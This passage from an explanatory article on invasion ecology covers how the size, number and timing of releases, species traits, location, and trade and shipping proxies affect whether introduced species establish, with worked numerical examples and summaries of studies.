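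*Stochastic models for the ecology and population genetics of introduced species* (Wittmann 2013), the thesis that contains the full study, explains the result by comparison with sport. A weak team should prefer a knockout tournament, where one lucky day can be enough, while a strong team should prefer a league with many matches. Similarly, a population that tends to shrink benefits from rare, large arrivals, while one that tends to grow benefits from small, frequent ones, partly because the first founders arrive sooner. If the population shrinks at some sizes and grows at others, large arrivals are better, because most of the delay in establishing comes from the sizes at which it shrinks.

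Strong Allee effects favour large groups, but under a weak Allee effect, populations reached the target size sooner when arrivals were small and frequent.

These results concern how long a species takes to reach a given population size when arrivals never stop. In the model it always reaches that size eventually, so the results do not directly give the chance that a fixed stock of 100 animals will establish. They do suggest that the total number of arrivals is usually a good summary of propagule pressure. In five of the seven situations that Wittmann and colleagues studied, the average number of individuals arriving per unit of time predicted the speed of invasion better than group size or frequency alone.

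Records of deliberate releases loosely fit this theory. Wittmann analysed seven of the dung beetle species released in Australia, and for five of them the best statistical model used only the total number released. An earlier analysis by Hopper and Roush found that average release size was the best predictor of establishment for two of three groups of parasitic insects released against caterpillars. These two groups established less often than the third, as one might expect if their small populations tended to shrink. But nobody had measured their growth rates independently, so the records don't test the theory.

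### Experiments with beetles and mysids

Cassey and colleagues found that release size and number of releases had similar average effects across studies. That comparison doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of animals among releases, because in most records, places with more releases also received more animals. Memmott and colleagues' psyllid experiment had a related problem, since their largest releases also had the highest totals.

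The experiment in *Parsing propagule pressure* avoided this by introducing exactly 20 red flour beetles to each of 842 small boxes of flour. Some boxes received all 20 at once. Others received ten in each of two generations, five in each of four, or four in each of five. The food was mostly corn flour, which was new to the beetles, and the researchers expected populations to grow on it by about 20% per generation. In about half the boxes, food quality changed at random from one generation to the next.

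By the seventh generation, about 98% of the populations founded with five releases of four beetles were alive, compared with about 80% of those founded with one release of 20 or two releases of ten. Part of this difference comes from timing, because populations founded in a single release had gone seven generations without new beetles, while those that received five releases had gone only three. Three generations after the last release, the success rate for five releases of four was 99%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate for one release of 20. The paper's subtitle says that the number of introductions, not their size, drives success, but this second comparison doesn't support so strong a claim.

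*The Relative Importance of Population Size, Colonist Quality, and Colonist Arrival Frequency* (Sinclair, 2018) describes an experiment by Sinclair and Shelley Arnott that had the opposite result. They used *Hemimysis anomala*, a mysid (a small shrimp-like crustacean) that reproduces sexually and has invaded the Great Lakes. They stocked 108 outdoor tanks with between 2 and 24 mysids each, either all at once or in two or four weekly batches. In the final week of monitoring, about 36% of the populations released all at once were still present, compared with 31% of those released in two batches and about 0% of those released in four.

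The two species differed in how well small groups survived. The flour beetles could multiply from a few individuals, and the researchers assumed that females had already mated when they arrived, so a small group could often last until the next release. The mysid populations tended to shrink in all the tanks, and many small batches apparently died before others could join them. Mysids swarm in nature, which helps them feed and reproduce, so an Allee effect is a plausible explanation for these losses.

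The evidence for it is indirect, however. If larger groups were safer, populations should have survived more often in tanks stocked with 24 mysids than in tanks stocked with 8, but Sinclair found no effect of stocking number on survival in the final week. One possible reason is that even 24 was far too few, since natural swarms can contain tens of thousands. In that case, most of the populations would probably have died out eventually, and the experiment measured how quickly they did so more than whether they could establish.

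Environmental variation does not explain the beetle result. The researchers varied the food enough to make growth fluctuate about as much as has been measured in wild birds, but by the seventh generation this had not detectably changed establishment or made repeated releases more useful. Harsher variation might have done so. In Grevstad's simulations, conditions were often bad enough to kill most of a population, and dividing the founders among separate places was especially helpful.

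Sexual reproduction does not by itself make one large release better. The copepod that Sinclair and Arnott tested alongside water fleas also has to mate, yet 75% of the populations founded with eight copepods at once died out, compared with 33% of those founded with a pair each week for four weeks. Each figure comes from only 12 tanks, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The result is still a reason not to apply the mysid finding to every species that needs a mate.

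### Separate sites and repeated releases at one site

Ten small releases can be spread across ten sites or repeated at one site, and the two approaches protect against different dangers. Suppose half of all sites are permanently unsuitable. In the earlier example, ten releases of 10 at different sites have a 62% chance of success, but ten releases at one randomly chosen site have only a 43% chance, because all of them fail if the site is bad. If the danger is instead a brief disaster that strikes in half of all years, and each group faces it only in its first year, ten yearly releases at one site also have a 62% chance.

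Repeated releases at one site can also overcome an Allee effect if they come quickly enough. Suppose a population needs 20 individuals to grow, and people release ten each month. If a small population loses 30% of its members between releases, it numbers 10 after the first release, 17 after the second and about 22 after the third, which is enough to grow. If it loses 60%, it never exceeds 17. If people made ten releases at ten different sites instead, every population would stay below the threshold in either case.

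Later arrivals can also replace a population that has already died out. Of the 602 beetle populations in *Parsing propagule pressure* that received more than one release, 104 died out and were restarted by the next release at least once, and 12 of those at least twice. Restarted populations survived less often, because the beetles that had already died could not add to the new founding group. By the seventh generation, 82% of the restarted populations were alive, compared with 92% of those that had not been restarted.

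An experiment can miss this benefit if releases end too early. Drake, Baggenstos and Lodge stopped adding water fleas once a population had died out, so they could not measure how often later arrivals would have restored it.

Newcomers may also have brought the beetles a genetic benefit, since the populations did better than a simulation without genetics had predicted. But a steady supply of newcomers can dilute useful adaptations. In *Adaptation and propagule pressure determine invasion dynamics* (2005), Travis, Hammershøj and Stephenson modelled founders poorly suited to their new environment and found that the population adapted fastest with an intermediate number of introductions.

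### Choosing what to reduce

Officials trying to prevent an invasion have the opposite goal, and they often find it easier to reduce the size of each release than the number of releases. They can require a shipper to remove most of the animals from a cargo, but stopping half of all shipments would be costly. Sinclair argues that reducing release size is a good general policy for species with Allee effects, as long as the remaining groups are small enough to fail on their own.

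When releases are large, making fewer of them can reduce the chance of establishment more than making each one smaller. Take two releases of 200 insects at separate sites, again with a 2% chance for each insect and a 50% risk of disaster at each site. The chance that at least one release succeeds is 74%. Halving the size of both releases lowers it only to 68%, because 100 insects are still likely to succeed wherever there is no disaster. Cancelling one release lowers it to 49%. Officials can compare such options with Stringham and Lockwood's method.

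Very frequent small releases remain a concern even if almost every one fails. In *Bycatch, bait, anglers, and roads*, Drake and Mandrak estimated that 0.088% of anglers' trips with live bait would carry round gobies, an invasive fish. Anglers made 4.2 million such trips a year, so about 3,700 would carry the fish. If many of those trips went to the same lake within a short time, gobies could accumulate there even though each angler brought only a few.

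The time between releases therefore matters too. Sinclair suggests that officials may need to space out introductions so that each small population has time to die out before more animals arrive. For the same reason, removing a newly established population may achieve little if more animals can still arrive from the same source. *Parsing propagule pressure* recommends preventing further introductions even where a species has already established.

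## Numbers released compared with species traits and location

Officials who cannot limit how many animals arrive can still choose which species to allow in, but this prevents invasions only if some species establish more easily than others and officials can identify them in advance. Biologists have looked for traits that predict establishment, such as body size, diet and breeding rate, and for features that make some places easy to invade. Many of their findings are hard to interpret because people release many more animals of some species than of others, and many more in some places than in others.

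### How popularity can look like a useful trait

Suppose large releases establish 80% of the time and small ones 30% of the time, whatever the species looks like. People like colourful birds, so 80% of colourful species get large releases, compared with 20% of dull ones. The success rates are then

$$\text{colourful: } 0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 70\%,$$

$$\text{dull: } 0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 40\%.$$

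Bright plumage has no effect on whether the birds establish, but a biologist who saw only these two rates might conclude that it helps, perhaps by attracting mates. Release size is a confounder, a third factor associated with both the trait and the outcome, which creates a misleading link between them. If the biologist compares releases of the same size, the apparent benefit of colour disappears.

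That correction depends on accurate records of release size. Suppose record-keepers put a fifth of the releases of each size in the wrong category. Among releases recorded as large, colourful species would succeed 77% of the time and dull ones 55%. Dull species seldom got large releases, so half of their releases recorded as large would really be small. Nearly three-quarters of the original 30-point gap would remain after the correction, even though plumage has no effect on success in this example. Historical counts contain many errors, so a trait that remains significant after a correction for numbers released could still reflect a species' popularity.

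Confounding can also make species that establish poorly seem better at it than they are. For example, people released so many game birds that the birds' overall record overstates their ability to establish.

Flower size in flowering rush, a water plant that has invaded the Great Lakes region, may be a real case of a misleading trait. *Propagule pressure* (Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac, 2006) describes two forms of the plant, and the one with larger flowers is more widespread. The likelier explanation is that gardeners preferred large flowers and brought in more of those plants. Large flowers could also help the plant spread by seed if they attracted more pollinators, but this is less likely because the large-flowered form produces very few viable seeds compared with the other.

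### Propagule pressure as a null model

Colautti and colleagues suspected this problem affected much of the research on invasions. They scanned about 1,000 abstracts and found 79 studies of the traits of successful invaders and 163 studies of the habitats invaders enter. For each trait or habitat feature, they counted how many comparisons favoured it, how many went against it and how many showed no difference.

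Only 3 of 13 species traits gave consistent results across all stages of invasion combined. Invaders tended to germinate well, produce many offspring and use habitats similar to those of the comparison species, which were usually natives. Body size was typical of the other ten traits, with invaders larger in eight comparisons, smaller in six and no different in three. Of six habitat features, only disturbance and plentiful resources gave consistent results.

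Only 29% of the studies considered propagule pressure. In those that did, it had a positive effect in 55 of 64 comparisons and a negative effect in none.

These counts may make traits look somewhat less reliable than they are. Four of the 13 traits had too few comparisons for a statistical test, including a history of invasion elsewhere, which was favourable in all six of its comparisons. Colautti and colleagues could test the other nine traits, and three were consistent. They relied on abstracts, which often leave out weak results, and this could have raised the scores for both propagule pressure and traits. Some of the propagule pressure studies covered the same introductions, such as those of birds to New Zealand. Most importantly, the counts measure how consistent an effect is, not how strong it is.

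Colautti and colleagues proposed that biologists treat propagule pressure as the null model for invasions, the baseline explanation to rule out first. To show why, they gave an example in which 15% of introduced species establish, whatever their traits. Half of a region's 1,000 plant species have large flowers, and nurseries export 160 large-flowered species and 40 small-flowered ones. Of these, 24 large-flowered and 6 small-flowered species establish abroad. Because 80% of the established species have large flowers, compared with only 50% of the region's species, large flowers seem to help species establish.

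Comparing the established species with introduced species that failed to establish removes this bias, because 80% of the failures also have large flowers. It would not remove the bias in the colourful bird example, where people introduced both kinds of species but released more individuals of one kind. To remove that bias, a researcher needs to know or control how many individuals were released.

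Experimenters can control the number of seeds introduced by sowing the same number in every plot. Colautti and colleagues cite two such experiments, by Burke and Grime and by Davis and Pelsor, which found that disturbance and available resources strongly affected whether newcomers established. A difference in the number of seeds cannot explain those results, so at least some effects of habitat are real.

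A series of successful invaders in the Great Lakes came from the same part of the world. Some biologists explain this by "invasional meltdown", in which early invaders make it easier for later ones to establish. Another explanation, consistent with the null model, is that ships may simply have brought more animals from that region than from others. Both explanations could be true, and a list of established species is not enough to distinguish between them.

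Other biologists have since extended the idea to the number of species introduced. *Colonization pressure* proposes using this number as a second null model, because ignoring it can distort explanations of where alien species occur.

### Traits that still matter after correction

Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues (2004), in *Global patterns of introduction effort and establishment success in birds*, applied this kind of correction to more than 600 bird introductions. The number released had the strongest relationship with success and was correlated with many of the variables that earlier researchers had thought important. Once they accounted for it, the only other variable still related to success was the range of habitats a species can live in, with generalists doing better than specialists.

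We would expect this if many of the other variables had mainly reflected popularity, but it doesn't prove that those variables have no effect. If nearly all the fast-breeding birds were released in large numbers and nearly all the slow breeders in small numbers, there would be few cases for separating the effect of breeding rate from that of release size.

Studies of plants have the same problem. In *Introduction bias affects relationships between the characteristics of ornamental alien plants*, Maurel, Hanspach and colleagues show that the apparent link between a garden plant's characteristics and its success in the wild depends partly on which plants people chose to introduce. In *Characteristics of the naturalized flora of Southern Africa*, Omer, Fristoe and colleagues report that such biases "are huge" and that the characteristics of the region's naturalized plants largely reflect which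 plants people chose to cultivate. They warn that ignoring the bias can make a characteristic seem more or less important than it is.

In mammals, breeding rate seems to matter even after accounting for which species people chose to introduce. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* reports that people were far more likely to introduce species that produce many young over a long reproductive life, so comparing established aliens with all the world's mammals would exaggerate the benefit of rapid breeding. But among the mammals that people did introduce, both higher reproductive output and greater introduction effort were associated with success. Allen, Street and Capellini likewise found that successful species have large and frequent clutches in *Fast life history traits promote invasion success in amphibians and reptiles*.

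Birds seem to follow a different pattern. In *Los secretos para ser una espècie invasora de éxito*, a summary of their research for a general audience, Sol, Maspons and colleagues (2012) report that the birds that establish tend to have small clutches and spread their breeding over many attempts. This is surprising, because a population that grows slowly stays small, and therefore at risk of dying out, for longer.

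Slow breeding could help an introduced bird by spreading the risk of failure over several attempts. Suppose each brood in an unfamiliar country has a 50% chance of failing completely, independently of the others. One bird has six chicks in a single brood, and another lives long enough to have six broods of one chick each. Both produce three surviving chicks on average, but the first has a 50% chance of producing none, compared with 1 in 64 for the second. A long-lived bird can also learn from early failures where to nest and what to eat. But if one disaster is likely to kill the adults, the bird that has all its chicks in one brood is better off.

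Breeding quickly may help an introduced lizard species establish but hinder an introduced parrot species. An analysis that combines lizards and parrots could find no effect of breeding rate even if it strongly affected both.

Behaviour may also matter. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* links the tendency to invent new behaviours to success in 688 bird species, measured as the proportion of each species' recorded introductions that established. This measure accounts for how many times people introduced a species but not, by itself, for how many birds they released each time.

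### How much depends on the place

People released similar average numbers of birds per species in Hawaii and New Zealand, but 56% of introductions succeeded in Hawaii and only 35% in New Zealand. At the bird slope of 0.96, an eightfold difference in the number released would produce a gap this large. The gap was not caused by differences in the kinds of birds the two places received. Across 13 regions, the average number released did not predict a region's success rate.

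In *Causes of exotic bird establishment across oceanic islands*, Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues (2005) used records from 41 islands and archipelagos to test the effects of numbers released, predators, competitors, human disturbance and variety of habitat on establishment. Only numbers released and predators remained in their final model, which covered the 30 islands with complete data.

The number of birds released had a very large effect. Releases of 11 to 100 birds had about a fifth the odds of success of releases of more than 100, and releases of up to 10 had about a twentieth. If releases of more than 100 birds succeeded 70% of the time, releases of 11 to 100 would succeed about 31% of the time and releases of up to 10 about 10% of the time.

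Birds were also more likely to fail on islands with more species of introduced predatory mammals, such as rats. Predation is a more convincing explanation for this because the number of introduced plant-eaters did not predict failure in the final model. Islands with many introduced predators tend to have many introduced plant-eaters too, so the number of predators could otherwise have reflected some other difference between islands. The estimated effect of predators is imprecise, only about two standard errors from zero.

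The apparent effect of human disturbance was confounded with the number of birds released. Case had earlier concluded that alien birds did better on islands that people had altered heavily, but had no data on the number released. In the 2005 data, success tended to be higher on islands with more people, but the trend disappeared when the researchers accounted for the number released. Those islands probably seemed easier to invade because larger human populations trade more and import more birds.

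Success also varies between larger regions. Blackburn and Duncan, in *Determinants of establishment success in introduced birds*, note that successful introductions are concentrated on islands and in the temperate zone. Biologists had taken this as evidence that the many native species of the mainland and the tropics keep newcomers out, but the physical environment could also explain the pattern. A bird from England, for example, is likely to find New Zealand's climate more familiar than the Amazon's, regardless of which other species live there.

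### The largest comparison for birds

Ranking the importance of numbers released, species traits and location fairly requires good data on all three. Location is the hardest to measure, according to Tim Blackburn in *What makes a successful alien introduction?*, because so many of its features could matter and the effects of some depend on the species. A cold winter, for example, is a problem for a tropical parrot but not for a starling. Closely related birds at a site may be competitors, but their presence also suggests that the site suits that kind of bird.

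In *Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide*, Redding and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 4,000 introductions of more than 700 bird species, using a new catalogue compiled by Ellie Dyer. They calculated how well the climate at each introduction site matched that of the species' native range. They also included data on weather, human impact, other species present and the birds' traits, and accounted for similarities between related species and between neighbouring sites.

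Features of the location together explained the most variation in whether alien birds established. The most important of these were human impact on the environment and how closely conditions matched those in the birds' native range. Birds were also more likely to establish where more alien species of other kinds already lived. Species traits and the number of founders mattered less than location but were still important.

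Blackburn and co-authors pointed out in 2020, in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, that founder number was still the best single variable in the analysis. This can be true even though the event group explains the least variation, because the location group contains many variables and the event group essentially one. In an invented example, four features of the location explain 6%, 5%, 4% and 3% of the variation, three traits explain 4%, 3% and 2%, and founder number explains 7%. Location then accounts for 18%, traits for 9% and founder number for 7%, although no other single variable explains more than 6%.

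Neither ranking shows which cause is more important in nature, because ranking groups favours causes with many measurements, and ranking single variables depends on how researchers divide up each cause. In the invented example, if researchers combined two location features, temperature match and rainfall match, into one climate score, that score could rank above founder number with no change in the data. The number of founders is the most useful information for an official who can collect only one piece about each introduction, but location better explains why most bird introductions fail.

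Earlier studies may have ranked founder number as the strongest predictor partly because they measured location crudely, for example by country name, which makes the effect of location look weaker. Errors in the old counts of founders also make the effect of founder number look weaker.

Blackburn considers the finding that alien birds do better among other aliens to be consistent with invasional meltdown. But a place where many aliens have established may instead have mild conditions, or it may receive more introductions of all species. Redding and colleagues included founder numbers in their analysis, which reduces the last concern but doesn't remove it, because people rarely record birds that escape from owners or dealers, and there are probably more of these where many people live.

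### Numbers and climate in two dung beetles

The Australian dung beetle releases suggest that the effect of one cause can depend on the others, which a single ranking of causes also ignores. Climate largely determined where *Onthophagus gazella* established, whereas the number released mattered more for *Onitis alexis*. Duncan tested how well each factor distinguished successful releases from failed ones. Each score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

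| Species | Number released | Climate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Onthophagus gazella* | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| *Onitis alexis* | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The importance of the number of beetles released depended on the species. It hardly mattered for *O. gazella*, but for *O. alexis* it separated successes from failures about as well as rainfall did and fit the records better overall.

For *O. gazella*, the number released could make a noticeable difference only at sites where the average temperature in the wettest three months was between about 15°C and 20°C. Outside that range, climate nearly always determined whether the species established. Few of Australia's sites seem to have been within that range.

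*Onitis alexis* did somewhat better at drier sites, but how much this mattered depended on the size of the release. Suppose each beetle has a 0.3% chance of founding a population at a dry site and half that at a wet one, which is close to what Duncan estimated. With 20 beetles, the chance of establishment is 6% at the dry site and 3% at the wet one. With 500, it is 78% and 53%. With 5,000, both releases are almost certain to succeed. The difference between the sites is therefore large at 500 beetles and small at 20 or 5,000.

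Duncan concludes that the effects of the environment are clearest at intermediate release sizes. He recommends fitting models in which the effect of the number released depends on the site, instead of listing which variables are statistically significant. A manager could also use such a model to work out how many beetles to release at a given site.

### Why numbers often predict better than traits

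In theory, a species' breeding rate should matter about as much as the number of founders. In the birth-death model, the average number of young that an individual produces in its lifetime is $R_0 = b/d$, so the chance that $n$ founders die out is

$$\left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^n = \frac{1}{R_0^{\,n}}.$$

With $R_0 = 1.2$, a population founded by ten birds dies out 16% of the time. Doubling the founders to 20 lowers this to 2.6%, and so does a modest increase in breeding success that raises $R_0$ from 1.2 to 1.44.

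The bird simulations by Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn gave a similar but far more detailed result. Four inputs accounted for more than 95% of the model's performance. The number of daughters a female produces in her lifetime (their version of $R_0$) and propagule pressure mattered most, while random changes in the environment and inbreeding mattered less. Overall, the demographic traits had a greater effect than the number of founders. Like any such ranking, this one depends on the range of values the researchers gave each input. The researchers also set the birds' breeding success themselves, so they knew it exactly.

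Nobody knows $R_0$ before a real introduction. A researcher can look up a bird's clutch size, but the number of daughters that survive to breed depends on the food, weather and predators at the new site. A bird that raises large families in England may raise none in a desert. Even a species with twice the usual clutch may die out if deaths outnumber births at the new site. The most important property of a species therefore depends partly on the location, and traits measured in the native range don't capture it.

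*Do Successful Invaders Exist?* describes three barriers that introduced animals must pass. They must find a suitable niche, then reproduce fast enough to make up for deaths, and finally become numerous enough to avoid extinction by chance. Different attributes help at each barrier. A varied diet, for example, may help a bird find food on arrival but do little for its breeding rate. The number of founders bears most directly on the last barrier, since a larger group starts closer to the size it needs to reach.

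A trait can also help in one place and harm in another. Suppose thick plumage raises success from 40% to 60% in cold places and lowers it from 60% to 40% in hot ones. If people release equal numbers of species in both, a worldwide analysis will show no effect of plumage. Releasing more individuals may make little difference in some places, but it seldom makes success less likely, so its effect does not cancel out this way.

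Founder numbers have another advantage because they differ between releases of the same species. House sparrows have much the same clutch size wherever people release them, so clutch size cannot explain why one release succeeds and another fails, but the number of birds released might. Researchers also have less evidence about traits than the size of their data suggests. A thousand introductions of 50 species provide up to a thousand different founder numbers but only 50 values for each trait, and fewer independent ones if many of the species are close relatives. Colautti and colleagues mention a case in which small birds seemed to establish more often than large ones, but the pattern reversed once the researcher took account of how closely the species were related.

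The choice of species for transport narrows the range of traits further. People mostly move animals that survive a voyage, breed in captivity and live well around humans, traits that probably also help after release. If every introduced mammal breeds fairly quickly, differences in breeding rate will explain little of their success, even though very slow breeders might nearly all have failed if introduced. Suppose the correlation between breeding rate and success would be 0.5 if people introduced mammals at random. If the introduced species vary only half as much in breeding rate as mammals in general, the correlation falls to about 0.28, and the share of variation in success explained by breeding rate drops from 25% to 8%.

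Traits may therefore matter more for species that people have not yet moved than past introductions suggest. This is a problem for officials who screen new imports by comparing them with past invaders. Colautti and colleagues warn that such a screen can ban a harmless species because it resembles species that people often introduced, and admit a dangerous one because people rarely traded similar species. A screen that worked well before may fail if imports start to come from a different part of the world.

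Approval can also raise the risk that officials assessed. Suppose each escaped individual of a species has a 0.1% chance of founding a population. If 50 escape, the chance of establishment is about 5%, and officials might reasonably rate the species as low risk. If that rating makes the species popular and 2,000 escape, the chance rises to 86%.

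## Estimating propagule pressure from trade, traffic and popularity

Acclimatisation societies and biological control agencies counted the animals they released because they wanted them to establish, but nobody counts the beetles in a crate or the seeds that blow out of a garden. For most accidental introductions, the only record is a list of the species that established. *Historical Accumulation of Nonindigenous Forest Pests in the Continental United States* (Aukema, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) provides such a list, with more than 450 alien insects and at least 16 pathogens of forest and urban trees. A list like this cannot show how many individuals of each species arrived, or which other species arrived and died out.

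Researchers therefore use proxies for the missing number, such as import value, ship visits or years on sale. On average, proxies have given about the same results as direct counts, but a particular proxy can be badly wrong.

### From goods to founders

Suppose $V$ consignments of goods arrive each year and a fraction $f$ of them carry a certain insect. Each of these holds $k$ insects on average, a fraction $s$ of the insects survive the journey, and a fraction $r$ of the survivors get out in a place where they could live. The number of founders per year is then

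$$N = V \times f \times k \times s \times r.$$

Researchers seldom know more than one or two of these factors. *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* (Haack and colleagues, 2014) estimates that about 13 million containers with wooden crates or pallets entered the United States in 2013. If 0.1% of them carried live wood-eating insects, 13,000 containers were infested. These would have released 650 founders if each held five insects and 1% escaped near suitable trees, or 65,000 if each held 50 and 10% escaped. Either total would be divided among many species and ports.

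A proxy that is proportional to $N$ is often enough to compare two years or two species, even if the absolute number is unknown. The proxy is proportional to $N$ if the other factors stay the same.

Import volume measures only $V$, so it becomes a poor guide to propagule pressure when the goods or their treatment change. A survey in New Zealand around 1990 found insects in about 4.3% of wood packaging, whereas the American figure after new treatment rules was about 0.11%. If both figures were typical of their time, imports would have had to grow almost fortyfold to bring in as many infested consignments as before. Ship visits have a similar weakness, since the density of organisms in ballast water "can vary hugely", according to the National Academies. Border interceptions measure a later stage of the pathway, but they also depend on how thoroughly inspectors search. Plant sales are recorded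 close to the point of release, but sales figures don't distinguish a houseplant kept in a flat from a shrub planted beside a river.

Random errors in a proxy tend to hide the effect of propagule pressure, but errors related to whether a species establishes are more serious because they can create the appearance of an effect that doesn't exist.

### More individuals or more species

Import totals also mix propagule pressure with colonization pressure. Suppose 100 alien species each arrive with 50 individuals, and each individual has a 1% chance of founding a population. About 40 species establish. If imports double because more of the same goods come from the same places, each species arrives with 100 individuals and about 63 establish. If imports double because goods also come from a new part of the world, bringing 100 different species with 50 individuals each, about 79 of the 200 species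 establish.

Interceptions or sales of a named species are proxies for propagule pressure because they concern one species at a time. Total imports and total ship traffic are proxies for both propagule pressure and colonization pressure, the number of species introduced. These totals can help predict how many species will establish in a country, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular species will.

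### Forecasts from import volume

Ecologists who survey a forest find many species in the first few plots and fewer new ones in each later plot. Levine and D'Antonio (2003) applied the same idea to trade, treating imports as the effort and established alien species as the finds. A common equation for such a species-accumulation curve is

$$S = cI^z,$$

where $S$ is the number of species so far, $I$ is the total volume of imports so far, and $c$ and $z$ are constants. With $z = 0.3$, doubling all the imports a country has ever received adds only 23% to its alien species.

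Levine and D'Antonio related past American imports to past invasions, then used projected imports to forecast new invasions. Times Higher Education reported their forecast as a rise of 16 to 24% by 2020 and gave the numbers as 492 insects, 34 plant pathogens and 18 molluscs.

The curve flattens partly because the species that travel most often tend to establish first and then no longer count as new. Some biologists therefore expected invasions to slow as the supply of new species ran down. *Depletion of heterogeneous source species pools predicts future invasion rates* tested this idea with bark beetles, which include a few species that travel often and many that travel rarely. It predicted that growing imports would give more of the rare travellers a chance to establish, roughly offsetting the loss of the common ones. Forecasts that ignore how often different species travel can therefore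 be too low.

Delays also make such forecasts difficult to check. Trade has grown more than thirtyfold since 1950, and Seebens and co-authors argued in 2015 that most of its effect on invasions had probably not yet appeared. A population may take decades to become large enough for anyone to notice. According to the US Forest Service's *History of Insect Invasions Offers Insight into the Future*, as many as a quarter of the alien insects established in the United States may still be undetected. A researcher who compares this year's imports with this year's discoveries will therefore be counting many species that arrived through much older trade.

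### Ships and boats

Shipping models try to estimate several steps in an invasion instead of only the first. Seebens, Gastner and Blasius (2013) used data on nearly 3 million movements by 32,000 ships between 1,469 ports in 2007 and 2008. Their summary for a general audience, ICBM's *The globalisation of marine coastal ecoregions caused by global shipping*, explains that they calculated three probabilities for each earlier port on a ship's route: the probability $A$ that a species from there would be alien to the port of arrival, the probability $B$ that the ship introduces it alive, and the probability $E$ that it establishes. The inputs include ballast water releases, differences in environment between ports, and biogeography (which species live where).

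The risk from one earlier port is the product $ABE$. If the risks from different ports are independent, the risk from the whole voyage is

$$P = 1-\prod_i (1-A_iB_iE_i),$$

where $i$ runs over the earlier ports.

The product of the three probabilities, and so the risk, can be highest for a port at an intermediate distance. The values in this example are invented and far higher than those for a real ship. A nearby port has much the same species, so $A$ is only 5%, but $B$ and $E$ are both 90%, and the product is 4%. A port on the other side of the world has $A = 95\%$, but few organisms survive the voyage ($B = 10\%$) and the water is less similar ($E = 50\%$), so the product is 5%. A port in between has $A = 60\%$, $B = 50\%$ and $E = 70\%$, so the product is 21%. The nearby port might send the most ships, in which case ranking the ports by ship visits would put them in the wrong order.

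The result is only as good as the estimates for each link. *Patterns of Ship-borne Species Spread* (2014) criticises models based on traffic alone, and notes that an earlier model that included environment simply assumed that risk depended on the difference between two ports' average yearly temperature and salinity. By that measure, a port with mild weather all year could match one with hot summers and freezing winters. Spadon, Vaidheeswaran and DiBacco (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Environmental Similarity and Vessel Mobility as Coupled Predictors*, compare ports month by month instead. They also multiply the risk by a constant factor below 1 for each extra leg of a route. With a factor of 0.5, a port three legs away contributes a quarter as much as a port one leg away. They rely on ship-tracking signals because detailed ballast records are often unavailable, so their method still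 doesn't include the number of organisms released.

For small boats there is usually no tracking at all. Researchers estimate trips between lakes with a gravity model, named after Newton's law because traffic rises with the size of a destination and falls with distance. In a common version, the number of boats that travel from town $i$ to lake $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = O_i\,\frac{W_j\,d_{ij}^{-\alpha}}{\sum_k W_k\,d_{ik}^{-\alpha}},$$

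where $O_i$ is the number of boats kept in the town, $W_j$ is the attractiveness of the lake (often its area), $d_{ij}$ is the distance and $\alpha$ measures how much boaters dislike driving. The sum covers every lake they could choose.

Suppose a town has 1,000 boats, and each can go to a lake of 10 square kilometres that is 20 km away or one of 40 square kilometres that is 80 km away. If $\alpha = 2$, 800 boats go to the near lake and 200 to the far one. If $\alpha = 1$, each lake gets 500. An error in $\alpha$ can therefore more than double the estimated number of boats that reach the far lake. To estimate how many mussels arrive, a researcher must also know how many of the boats were recently in infested water and how many mussels each one carries. Leung, Drake and Lodge's zebra mussel study had this difficulty.

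Gravity models can be tested on cargo ships, because the ships' actual movements are on record. *The complex network of global cargo ship movements* (2010) simulated the spread of invasive species between ports, first with the real movements and then with traffic from a gravity model, and the results differed significantly. Earlier researchers without such records had to assume some traffic between every pair of ports. Gravity models may work better for weekend boaters, who choose their own lakes, than for ships, which follow contracts. Still, the ship results are a good reason to check the models against surveys of where boaters go.

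### Border interceptions

In a study of the spruce bark beetle, Ward defines an interception as the detection of at least one individual of a pest in imported goods. The main American database had more than 2.5 million interception records by 2014. Haack and colleagues explain why these records can't be used as counts of arrivals. Inspectors choose the shipments they consider risky, may stop searching once they find the first serious pest, and do not record shipments in which they find nothing, so one record could represent one beetle or a thousand.

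Some changes in the records probably do reflect changes in arrivals. Interceptions in Chinese wood packaging rose through the 1990s, then fell sharply in 1999, just after the United States began to require treatment. But interceptions of longhorned beetles rose after people discovered the Asian longhorned beetle in New York in 1996, apparently because the discovery led agencies to pay more attention to wood packaging.

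Random inspections avoid this problem, but they find few pests. In a separate American programme, inspectors sampled about two containers a week at each of more than 40 ports. From 2003 to 2009 they checked 34,981 consignments with wood packaging and found wood pests in 50. Fifty infested consignments are enough to estimate an overall infestation rate but far too few to estimate arrivals for each species.

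For individual species, then, researchers have to use the ordinary records. In *Predicting how altering propagule pressure changes establishment rates of biological invaders*, Brockerhoff, Kimberley and colleagues (2014) analysed 13,828 interceptions of 444 species of bark and longhorned beetles in the United States and New Zealand between 1949 and 2008. They estimated that 2,468 species could arrive in total, including those inspectors had never found.

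Of the 21 species in these groups that established in the United States from 1909 to 2008, 18 appear in the interception records. About 4% of the 444 intercepted species established, compared with 3 of roughly 2,000 others, or 0.15%. The second percentage is uncertain because the estimate of 2,468 species depends on how many established without being intercepted. Still, interceptions clearly help predict which species are likely to establish. Species that nobody has intercepted can also establish, and *Considering unseen arrivals in predictions of establishment risk* proposes a model that allows for them. Frequent interception does not guarantee establishment, since the spruce bark beetle was intercepted 286 times and has not established.

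Brockerhoff and colleagues found that establishment does not rise in proportion to arrivals. Measures such as heat treatment must therefore be highly effective to reduce future invasions substantially. The dose-response curve for a single species also flattens, but the result for many species depends on the mixture. Suppose that over several decades, ten common species each have a 98% chance of establishing and 1,000 rare ones each have a 0.5% chance. If every species follows the simplest curve, the expected numbers of newly established species are as follows.

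| Cut in arrivals | From 10 common species | From 1,000 rare species | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

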